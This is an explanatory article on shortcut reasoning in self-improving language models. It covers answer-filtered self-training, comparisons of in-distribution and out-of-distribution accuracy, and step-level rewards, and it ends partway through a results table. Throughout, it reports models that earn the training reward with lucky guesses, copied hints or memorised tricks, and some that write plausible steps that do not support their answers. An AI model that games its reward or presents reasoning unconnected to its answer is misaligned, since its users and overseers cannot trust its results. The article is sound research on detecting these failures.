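# Out-of-distribution tests for shortcut reasoning in self-improving language models

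## Self-training, shortcuts and the two accuracies to compare

A self-improving language model trains on text it wrote. In work on reasoning, the text is usually a worked solution to a problem in mathematics, programming or logic, and only solutions that pass some check enter the training set. Developers like the method because human-written solutions are scarce and expensive. Its weakness is that the check usually covers only the final answer, so when the model's score goes up, it may be reasoning better or it may have learned a trick that happens to fit the training problems. Researchers try to tell which by comparing the model's accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind with its accuracy on problems altered so that the trick stops working.

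### The self-training loop

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a plain version of the loop on Google's PaLM 2 models. Their problems came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with known answers, and APPS, a set of programming tasks with test cases. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 to each APPS problem, with some randomness so that the solutions differ.
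2. A verifier (whatever decides that an output counts as correct) marks each solution 1 or 0. For MATH it compares the final answer with the answer key. For APPS it runs the code on the test cases. Solutions marked 0 drop out, and at most 10 per problem stay in, because easy problems would otherwise swamp the set.
3. The researchers fine-tune the base model, meaning the model as it was before self-training began, on the solutions that remain.
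4. The tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Methods differ mainly in how they use the samples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Singh and colleagues used, trains the model to imitate the accepted solutions by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. For a problem x and a solution y, the loss is −r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where r is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it, so rejected solutions contribute nothing.

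Preference training also uses the wrong solutions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a loss over pairs of outputs, now known as DPO. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β[m(y_w) − m(y_l)]), where y_w is the preferred output, y_l the rejected one, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from a frozen reference copy. The term m(y) is the log of the ratio of the model's current probability for y to the reference copy's probability for y. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Human labellers chose the preferred output in the original method, but in a self-training loop a verifier can do this by pairing a right solution with a wrong one to the same problem.

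Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats the loop in much smaller steps, with fresh samples from the latest version of the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, introduced the name for a scheme that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If two solutions out of eight are right and receive 1, while the other six receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution a weight of about +1.7 and each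 wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal.

These differences are secondary to the question of shortcuts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on self-training, showed that fine-tuning on filtered solutions approximates a reinforcement-learning objective, the expected number of correct answers across the training problems. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise writes the RLVR objective as expected reward over the training distribution, so problems outside that distribution do not enter the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. A lucky trick and a sound derivation can therefore receive the same reward if they reach the same answer.

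### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the intended reasoning, and fails when that distribution changes. The concept comes from earlier work on neural networks, much of it on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. The network went by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

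Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on those new examples too, so testing on held-out data, the standard precaution in machine learning, detects overfitting but misses shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

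### HANS, the classic test

The best-known demonstration with language, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), predates the training of chatbots on their own reasoning. It studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence guarantees that another is true. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" guarantees "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by parsing the sentences or by noticing that the second reuses words from the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", a model that relies on word overlap will still answer yes, which is now wrong.

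Training on MNLI, the standard training set for the task, does little to discourage models from using the overlap rule. Among its 392,702 examples, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. They then used sentence templates to build a test set called HANS, with 30,000 examples covering three versions of the rule, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit within it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest.

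They tested four models that had trained on MNLI. The ranges below run across the three versions of the rule.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS, overlap points the right way | HANS, overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT (then state of the art) | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

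Guessing would score 50% in either half of HANS. The models scored far below that in the last column, which means they kept giving the wrong answer that the overlap rule predicts. A general weakness with odd sentences would not produce this pattern. Scoring the halves separately makes the pattern visible. BERT's average over all of HANS is about 55%, which on its own would suggest that it was more or less guessing.

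McCoy and colleagues also checked whether HANS was simply too hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with the 92% another team had measured on MNLI, so the sentences are harder for people. But the workers scored about the same whether or not word overlap suggested the right answer (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. When 30,000 HANS-style examples were added to its training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, so its design had not prevented it from doing the task. Some of that gain may come from memorising templates, since BERT did well on some sentence types left out of the added data but scored 0% on others.

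These results are old, and the numbers do not carry over to current models. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tuned the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 128 MNLI examples and measured 61.5% on HANS, but that figure covers both halves of HANS together, so it cannot be compared with the 1–16% in the last column. Later experiments on self-training kept the HANS design, in which researchers guess the shortcut in advance and then write problems on which it gives a known wrong answer.

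### Same generator, or a stated shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) problem comes from a source or setting that differs from that of the training problems in a stated way. This difference is called the shift. A problem can be new to the model and still be in-distribution (ID). For example, if a program generates random three-digit sums and a model trains on some of them, the remaining sums are ID because they come from the same generator with the same settings. Experiments on self-training mostly use four kinds of shift.

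| Shift | Training problems | OOD problems |
|---|---|---|
| Larger size | Sums of shorter numbers | Sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers |
| New combination of skills | Some problems on percentages, others on unit conversion | Problems that need both |
| Changed names or rules | Card puzzles in which a jack counts as 10 | The same puzzles with the jack as 11 |
| Another benchmark | MATH, competition problems | GSM8K, grade-school word problems |

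The longer sums come from Zelikman and colleagues, and the move from MATH to GSM8K comes from Singh and colleagues. The other two rows are illustrations.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different, from concept shift, where the relation between input and output changes. Longer sums are a covariate shift because the rules of addition stay the same. Changing a jack's value to 11 is closer to a concept shift because the same cards then require a different answer. Concept shifts can be more informative because a model that still applies the old rule will give a wrong answer that the experimenter can compute in advance, as on HANS.

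Switching benchmarks is the loosest of the four. Topic, wording, difficulty and answer format may all change together, so you can't tell from a drop in the score which of them caused it. Switching can still pick up differences that an ID test misses. Singh and colleagues compared two versions of their loop on code, one restarting from the base model each round and the other continuing from the previous round's model. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the version that restarted did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

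Geirhos and colleagues recommend that a good OOD test have three features: a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and problems on which most current models struggle. The third helps researchers find weaknesses worth studying, but it also means that they often choose OOD problems because they are hard. A model may then score lower on the OOD test than on the in-distribution test because the problems are harder, not because it relies on shortcuts. Testing one shift also doesn't show how a model will handle others. After Boglioni and colleagues tuned OPT 30B, an older open model, on one language-inference set, it scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, both of which are OOD sets. Guessing on PAWS gives 50%.

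### Measuring the gap

Let A_ID(t) be the model's accuracy on ID test problems after round t of self-training, and A_OOD(t) its accuracy on OOD problems. The ID–OOD gap is

G(t) = A_ID(t) − A_OOD(t).

Round 0 is the base model. G(t) alone is weak evidence of shortcuts, because the OOD problems may be harder. Ten-digit sums, for example, offer more chances for error than three-digit sums. OOD problems can also be easier. GSM8K is easier than MATH, so a model that trains on MATH and is tested on GSM8K may start with a negative gap. The change from the base model, G(t) − G(0), is more useful, because any difference in difficulty that existed before training appears in both terms and at least roughly cancels.

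Suppose a model scores 60% on ID problems and 40% on OOD problems before training, then 75% and 38% after it. The gap grows from 20 points to 37. Someone who tested only the trained model might attribute all 37 points to training, when 20 were there already. The other 17 come from a 15-point rise on ID problems and a 2-point fall on OOD problems.

If each test set has 500 problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the apparent OOD fall could easily be noise. The 17-point growth is unlikely to be noise, since its standard error is only a little over 4 points even if the four scores are treated as independent. The safe conclusion from this example is that training helped a good deal on ID problems and not at all on OOD ones.

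The change in the gap is also a flawed measure, because using it means expecting each point of ID improvement to bring exactly one point of OOD improvement. Suppose the same base model had gone to 90% ID and 60% OOD accuracy. The gap would have grown by 10 points, but the model would also solve 50% more OOD problems than before, which would not suggest a shortcut. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this assumption by fitting a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score across many checkpoints of a training run, then measuring how far each checkpoint lies above or below it. Few experiments save enough checkpoints for that. A simpler remedy is to report all four accuracies and interpret the ID and OOD changes separately.

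### Reading the two changes

If both scores rise, training has improved something that also helps on the OOD problems. That may be reasoning, or it may be putting the answer in the format the verifier accepts. A shortcut can also raise both scores if the cue it depends on is still present in the OOD problems. For example, the star-and-moon network would have passed a test that changed the shapes' sizes but not their positions.

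If only the ID score rises, as in the worked example, the model's gain is limited to the kind of problems it trained on. The model may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned a sound method that it cannot yet extend beyond one family of problems. Wrong answers that match what a suspected shortcut would produce, as they did on HANS, make the case for a shortcut much stronger than the two accuracies alone can.

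The most suspicious result is an OOD score that falls while the ID score rises. The trained model can no longer solve some OOD problems that the base model could, as one would expect if a narrow trick had replaced a more general method. Other kinds of damage from training can produce the same pattern, so this result is also evidence of a shortcut but not proof.

When both scores fall, a shortcut is unlikely to be the cause, because a shortcut by definition keeps working on ID problems. Overfitting or unstable training is a more likely cause. Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with code. Most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores on both APPS and HumanEval while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. They suspected overfitting, because they had only 2,342 APPS problems to train on.

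## How filtering by final answer can reinforce a shortcut

Fine-tuning on solutions with the right answer reinforces whatever reasoning produced them, good or bad. The harm depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a correct answer, compared with how often good reasoning does.

### Lucky answers in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested STaR on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by today's standards. They started the usual loop by giving the model a few example rationales, which are short pieces of reasoning that come before the answer.

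A loop like this stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed problems add nothing to the training set. STaR therefore adds a step called rationalisation. For each problem the model got wrong, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. If the new rationale ended in that answer, it joined the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices, the loop reached 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it. GPT-J had scored 36.6% with only worked examples in the prompt, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without rationales.

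Some of the rationales behind correct answers were poor. One question asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that he was at a train station, the answer in the key. In this variant of the experiment, the model saw some hints during training and had apparently learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its rationale. In other cases, the model just restated the question and named the right choice.

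Filtering by final answer caused less trouble in arithmetic, because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum. On a question with five choices, a guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as picking the choice closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks where guesses are often right, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering these out as an open problem. Sampling with more randomness produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition the model's written working degenerated into nonsense.

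Self-training still seems to have improved the reasoning on average. When crowd workers compared rationales for questions that GPT-J got right both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), which tested a related method, also found right answers with wrong reasons, but the model still improved on most tasks.

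### Certified proofs on true-or-false problems

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tried STaR on the kind of task the warning was about. Each problem in their dataset, PrOntoQA, lists some rules and facts, often about invented creatures ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and asks whether a further statement is true or false. Solving a problem takes one to five inferences, but a random guess is right half the time.

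They also built a tool that checks the inferences. The model first rewrites the assumptions in formal notation. Whenever the model begins an inference, a theorem prover lists everything that follows in one step from what the model has already established, and the tool restricts the model to that list. If the prover confirms at the end that the chain of inferences proved or disproved the statement, the solution counts as certified.

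Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta, with 200 problems per round.

| How the model wrote its solutions | Which solutions it trained on | Accuracy on unseen PrOntoQA problems |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | All with the right answer | No meaningful gain |
| With the tool | All with the right answer | From 72% to 80% after one round |
| With the tool | Only certified ones with the right answer | Up to 86% |

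The two runs with the tool give the fairest comparison, because they differ only in the filter. The looser filter accepted solutions where the model made a few valid inferences, got stuck and guessed correctly. Comparing either of them with the run without the tool is less informative, because the tool also changes how the model writes.

The test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so these are in-distribution scores. They suggest that lucky guesses hold back learning, but they don't show that the model learned a shortcut. Poesia and colleagues avoided a similar dataset, ProofWriter, for this experiment because it contains shortcuts that a model quickly picks up in fine-tuning.

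A certificate guarantees that the conclusions follow from the model's formal version of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that this version matches the original. In the tests before self-training, mistranslations usually left the model unable to prove anything. Only 1.6% of solutions with the tool formally derived a wrong answer.

To test transfer, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems that needed at least three inferences. They tested it without the tool on ReClor, a set of four-choice questions from exams such as the LSAT. The base model scored 52.5%. Training on ordinary solutions raised this to 58.3%, and training on solutions written with the tool raised it to 65%. The ordering was similar on six legal reasoning tasks.

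Out-of-distribution accuracy rose even when the filter checked only answers. Part of the gain may have come from a change in response style. In one published example, the base model examined all four options at length, rejected them all and answered "None of the options". Both tuned versions wrote one sentence of reasoning and chose the correct option.

### The selection effect

A short calculation shows when an answer filter makes a shortcut more common. Suppose a share s of the model's samples uses a shortcut that is right with probability a on training problems. The rest use real reasoning, which is right with probability r. The filter keeps a fraction sa of all samples from the shortcut and (1 − s)r from real reasoning, so the shortcut's share of the kept solutions is

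s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)r).

If fine-tuning makes the model imitate the kept solutions in the same proportions, s′ is the shortcut's share in the next round.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let s = 0.2, a = 0.9 and r = 0.6. Suppose the shortcut is right only 10% of the time under the shift, while real reasoning stays at 60%. Out of 100 samples on training problems, 20 use the shortcut and 18 of those pass, while 80 use real reasoning and 48 of those pass. The shortcut now makes up 18 of the 66 kept solutions, or 27%. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

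| Rounds of training | Shortcut's share | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID–OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| 1 | 27% | 68% | 46% | 22 points |
| 2 | 36% | 71% | 42% | 29 points |
| 3 | 46% | 74% | 37% | 37 points |

Judged only by its in-distribution (ID) score, the model would seem to improve steadily. Its real reasoning is as good as it was at the start, but the model uses it less often.

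Each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut, s/(1 − s), by a/r, which is 1.5 here. After ten rounds the shortcut's share would be about 94%. If r is above a, the same filter shrinks the shortcut's share toward zero. With the two training accuracies swapped, its share would fall from 20% to 7% in three rounds. A shortcut therefore spreads only if it is more accurate on the training problems than the model's own reasoning, which is more likely when those problems are hard for the model.

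Plain guessing rarely meets that condition, but the filter may remove it slowly. If half the samples are guesses and real reasoning is right 70% of the time, one round of filtering cuts the share of guesses to 42% on true-or-false problems and 22% on problems with five choices. If the answer can be any number, almost no guesses survive. The slow removal on true-or-false problems fits the warning about yes-or-no questions.

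The calculation assumes that:

- a and r stay fixed, although training may also improve the real reasoning, and the shortcut starts to decline once r passes a;
- the model reproduces the mix of methods in its training data exactly;
- every accepted solution has equal weight, which a cap on solutions per problem would change;
- the model uses the shortcut equally often on all problems, including those under the shift.

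Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a complete way of responding to prompts, and let training change only the weights. Under idealised gradient ascent, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest training reward shrinks towards zero, regardless of how the policies behave on other problems. The proof doesn't cover training that changes the policies themselves, as real training can.

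Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that makes the effect easy to see. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. It came to respond almost always as Alice. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The same questions were used under both labels, so the fall can't reflect a lack of knowledge. The experiment shows that selection can have this effect, but because the researchers deliberately trained the two characters into the model, it doesn't show that the effect is common.

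Evidence from more ordinary reinforcement learning is mixed. *FAPO* (2025) reported flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct solutions that various models wrote before training. The share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose during training. In the calculation above, a constant share means that flawed and sound reasoning pass the filter equally often, so this result is evidence against a steadily growing share, at least for flawed reasoning in general.

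*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that RLVR made right answers with inconsistent reasoning much more frequent in models that reason about images and text. This raised answer accuracy, but the share of answers that were both right and supported by the reasoning did not change. The effect can be severe when the training data contain a known shortcut. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on such a dataset, with questions about what people in a story believe, cut the logical consistency of the model's reasoning from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, as scored by another language model.

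### Why a learner may prefer the shortcut

The selection calculation assumes the model already uses a shortcut. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a model might learn one. They compared two ways of learning from the same worked solutions. An ordinary chain-of-thought model reads the whole trace (everything written so far). A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context that contains only what belongs to that subproblem, then passes the answer back.

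Their theory describes learning as choosing the rule with the shortest description that fits all the training data. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training strings have at most four symbols, so the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings fits perfectly and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

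A full trace allows many more such rules. For instance, an intermediate result might happen to equal the final answer in every training problem, and copying it is simpler than doing the remaining work. Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace model can also represent the recursive method with little overhead, so limited expressiveness does not explain why it would learn the shortcut instead.

Their central theorem concerns a full-trace rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that needs only the current subproblem. Such a rule must fail on at least one training subproblem when it appears on its own, even though the rule gives the right output for it inside the original trace. If the rule gave the same outputs on all the isolated subproblems, it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the current subproblem, so it would have to be shorter than itself,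 which is impossible.

The theorem assumes that the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem, that the model fits its training data perfectly, and that a shorter shortcut exists. It doesn't prove that real datasets contain such a shortcut, or that ordinary training finds the shortest rule. It also guarantees only one failure, so OOD accuracy could be almost unchanged. Adding the isolated subproblems to the training data rules out the case the theorem describes, although a learner could still pick a rule that depends on the surrounding trace.

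Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The recursive and full-trace models were both nearly perfect on traces up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times that long, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the full-trace model 24.5%.

Long traces might simply be hard, so the researchers also built six training sets in which some feature of the full trace always revealed the answer. The full-trace model scored at least 99.7% on ID problems in all six. When the feature no longer matched the answer, its accuracy was 0.3% to 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers were those the shortcut predicts. The recursive model, which could not see the feature, scored at least 86%. As on HANS, the wrong answers suggest that the model used the shortcut. The experiment shows that a model can learn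 a shortcut from correct traces, but a program wrote those traces, so it did not test training on traces the model generates itself.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, compared rewarding final answers with step-level supervision, in which a checker scores each step of a solution. The checker is usually another trained model, called a process reward model.

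Chen and colleagues model each problem as having two features, the reasoning it requires (C) and a surface cue that predicts the reward during training (S). They assume that C doesn't help predict the training reward once S is known, and that S is much easier to learn. A model can then do about as well in training by representing S alone, and they conclude that answer-only training favours this outcome. But they assume that the optimiser favours easily learned features, rather than deriving this from how training works.

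They also argue that more data of the same kind won't help. If the shortcut works on a fraction η of problem types, and the average loss on the others is at least δ, then the OOD loss is at least (1 − η)δ regardless of the number of training examples. The bound assumes the model already relies entirely on the shortcut, so it doesn't show that large datasets lead to such a model.

Step-level supervision can exclude the shortcut if the shortcut cannot produce steps that pass the check. This condition may not hold, because a model can write plausible steps around an answer it reached some other way. Chen and colleagues argue that an imperfect checker may suffice if its blind spots differ from the model's.

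The selection calculation suggests that even an imperfect checker can reverse the trend. Suppose the checker passes all sound solutions and a fraction q of the shortcut solutions that reach the right answer. The shortcut's pass rate then falls from a to qa, and its share shrinks if qa is below r. With the earlier values of a = 0.9 and r = 0.6, q must be below two thirds, so a checker that rejected 40% of these shortcut solutions would be enough.

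Chen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite 472 problems from MATH with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The suspected shortcut is to ignore the new rule and apply the ordinary one learned in earlier training. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Training reward | Ordinary problems | Changed rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 points |
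| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 points |

The two kinds of training differ by less than 2 points on ordinary problems and by 15 to 30 points under the changed rule, so an in-distribution test would have missed nearly all of the difference. The models trained on final answers often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one, as we would expect if they relied on the suspected shortcut. However, the comparison leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show whether rewarding answers widened the gap between ordinary and changed-rule problems or rewarding steps narrowed a gap that was already there.

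Chen and colleagues also note that, with answer-only rewards, the larger Qwen model has the larger gap, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. The evidence for this is weak because the larger model scored higher on both sets of problems. They acknowledge that they tested no very large models and that real shortcuts are often subtler than reverting to a familiar rule.

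The effect of step-level supervision depends heavily on how the scores are used in training. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimising a process reward model's scores directly is unstable because the solutions change during training. Its method uses the scores only to choose samples, keeping solutions with correct answers and strong steps, and those with wrong answers and weak steps. This improved both the answers and the reasoning. *FAPO* reported gains from a simpler approach, which treats correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, although the gains came slowly at first. Flawed solutions may be useful early on, when the model can't yet produce sound ones.

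*Prioritizing the Best* got its best results by ranking the correct solutions to the same problem against one another. With this method, 54.7% of answers were both right and supported by the reasoning, compared with 47.4% under plain RLVR. When *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) rewarded steps alone on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the solutions often contradicted themselves, probably because each step looked plausible on its own. A formal proof checker avoids this weakness, but it needs problems that can be put into formal notation. Even an automatic checker can be too lenient, for example by accepting a list of individual cases when the task called for a general rule.

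## Training on one mathematics benchmark and testing on another

Testing a self-trained model on a second benchmark is easy because the problems and answer key already exist, but it is also the least controlled kind of distribution shift. Two groups of researchers ran this test in mathematics, and both reported higher scores on the training benchmark and lower scores on others. Their models came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but results of this kind are still hard to interpret.

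### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wu, Li and Liu introduced the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where accuracy on a benchmark rises while broader abilities decline. Their closest analysis used Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

In the first round, they fine-tuned Mistral on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Self-training began from the resulting model, called the starting model below. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 solutions to every training problem, and the answer key decided which were right. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of using these solutions:

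- iterative SFT, which trains on the right solutions only;
- iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions;
- a mixture, which alternates between the two.

They then tested the models on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty.

| Loop | GSM8K, starting model | GSM8K, best later round | MATH algebra overall | Relative gap between easy and hard algebra |
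|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative SFT | 61.8% | 68.9% | Fell | Widened |
| Iterative DPO | 61.8% | 71.0% | Rose | Widened |
| Mixture | 61.8% | 72.8% | Fell | Widened |

The GSM8K gains are slightly overstated because they come from the round with the highest test score. Gains usually levelled off or reversed after four or five rounds.

Iterative SFT and the mixture raised the in-distribution score but lowered the out-of-distribution score, which is the most suspicious combination. Iterative DPO raised both. All three loops used the same training problems and accepted solutions based only on the final answer, so answer filtering by itself can't explain why two of them scored lower on algebra.

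Iterative DPO may have done less damage than SFT because it changed the model less, not because learning from wrong solutions improves reasoning. For Mistral, the SFT rounds used ten times the learning rate of the DPO rounds and three passes through the data instead of one. DPO also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

### Group disparity

Wu and colleagues were not reassured by the DPO result. They calculated a measure called group disparity from the accuracy on the easiest problems, A₁, and on the hardest, A₅:

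group disparity = (A₁ − A₅) / A₁.

Disparity increased in all three loops. The paper concluded that DPO improved the overall score by fitting simpler problems at the expense of harder ones.

The measure can't establish that on its own, because the disparity can widen even when a model improves on both easy and hard problems. Suppose a model solves 50% of level 1 problems and 10% of level 5 problems. Its disparity is (50 − 10)/50, or 80%. If training raises the two scores to 60% and 11%, the disparity becomes (60 − 11)/60, or about 82%.

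This happens because disparity equals 1 − A₅/A₁, which rises whenever the hard score grows by a smaller percentage than the easy one. In the example, the easy score grew by a fifth and the hard score by a tenth. The measure can also mislead in the other direction. If the scores had fallen from 50% and 10% to 40% and 9%, disparity would have dropped to 77.5%, which looks like progress although the model got worse at both levels.

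To show that a model improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, researchers need evidence that its accuracy on the hard ones fell. They also need enough hard problems to measure the change reliably. With 300 problems at level 5, a change from 10% to 11% is three problems. A model with a real but modest improvement in algebra might also gain most on easy problems, where it was already close to the right answer, so the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems could widen without shortcuts.

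### The exception at 70 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues repeated the mixed loop on LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger model from 2023. Training on GSM8K raised its accuracy on MATH, whereas the same loop had lowered Mistral's. They suggest that the ability to generalise to out-of-distribution problems may emerge as models get larger.

The two runs also differed in training method. Wu and colleagues updated all of Mistral's weights, but to save computing power they trained the larger model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of added ones. Training fewer weights might preserve more of the model's existing abilities. With only one run at this size, the effect of scale can't be separated from that of LoRA.

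In every loop, the solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Wu and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may have reduced OOD accuracy, but the results for LLaMA-2-70B and for Mistral under DPO cast doubt on that explanation, because OOD accuracy rose in both cases. The accuracy tests also used only the model's most likely answer, so a loss of variety among its other answers wouldn't directly lower the score.

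### Could the starting model already solve the new problems?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether self-training gave Mistral any new ability. They collected the test problems that a later model answered correctly and the starting model got wrong when each gave one answer per problem. They then let the starting model try these problems again up to 64 times, with some randomness. The share it solved at least once in N tries (pass@N) rose quickly with N and came close to 100%.

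For example, in one GSM8K problem, a 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings of 250 calories each, and someone with 200 calories left for the day wants to know how many grams they can eat. The starting model's first answer was 1,050 grams, because it subtracted 200 calories from the bag's 1,250 and treated the result as a weight. Sampled solutions from the early rounds already included the right answer, 48 grams. After further rounds of DPO, the model gave 48 as its first answer.

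Wu and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. This fits the selection calculation above, in which filtering changes how often a model uses each of its methods without adding a new one. The gain is still useful. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that model to be right on the first attempt is a large improvement for anyone who asks only once.

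The check is also easier to pass on some benchmarks than on others. Wu and colleagues included CommonsenseQA, where a model guessing at random among five choices is almost certain to be right at least once in 64 attempts, so a high pass@64 on that benchmark is not evidence of reasoning. Random guessing is much less of a problem on GSM8K and MATH, although a sampled solution can still reach the right answer through faulty steps.

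It would help to test the starting model on the problems that the later model still gets wrong. If the starting model also solved most of those, a high score on the newly solved problems would be weaker evidence. Counting the problems that the starting model solved and the later model lost would show how much of the apparent gain was turnover. Even with these additions, the check can't distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning, because training could have made either more frequent. Researchers have also used pass@N on logic puzzles, where the training problems are easier to control.

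### Superficial self-improved reasoners

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, reported a similar pattern and interpreted it more strongly. They call models that improve on the training benchmark but lose general reasoning ability "superficial self-improved reasoners", and they attribute this to memorisation of the training data.

They ran STaR-style loops on GSM8K and on MATH, filtering by final answer. The main OOD tests were SAT-Math, taken from the American college entrance exam, and MAWPS, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The models were Llama2-7B (2023), Llama3-8B (2024) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024). The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points.

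| Model | GSM8K (ID) | SAT-Math (OOD) | MAWPS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
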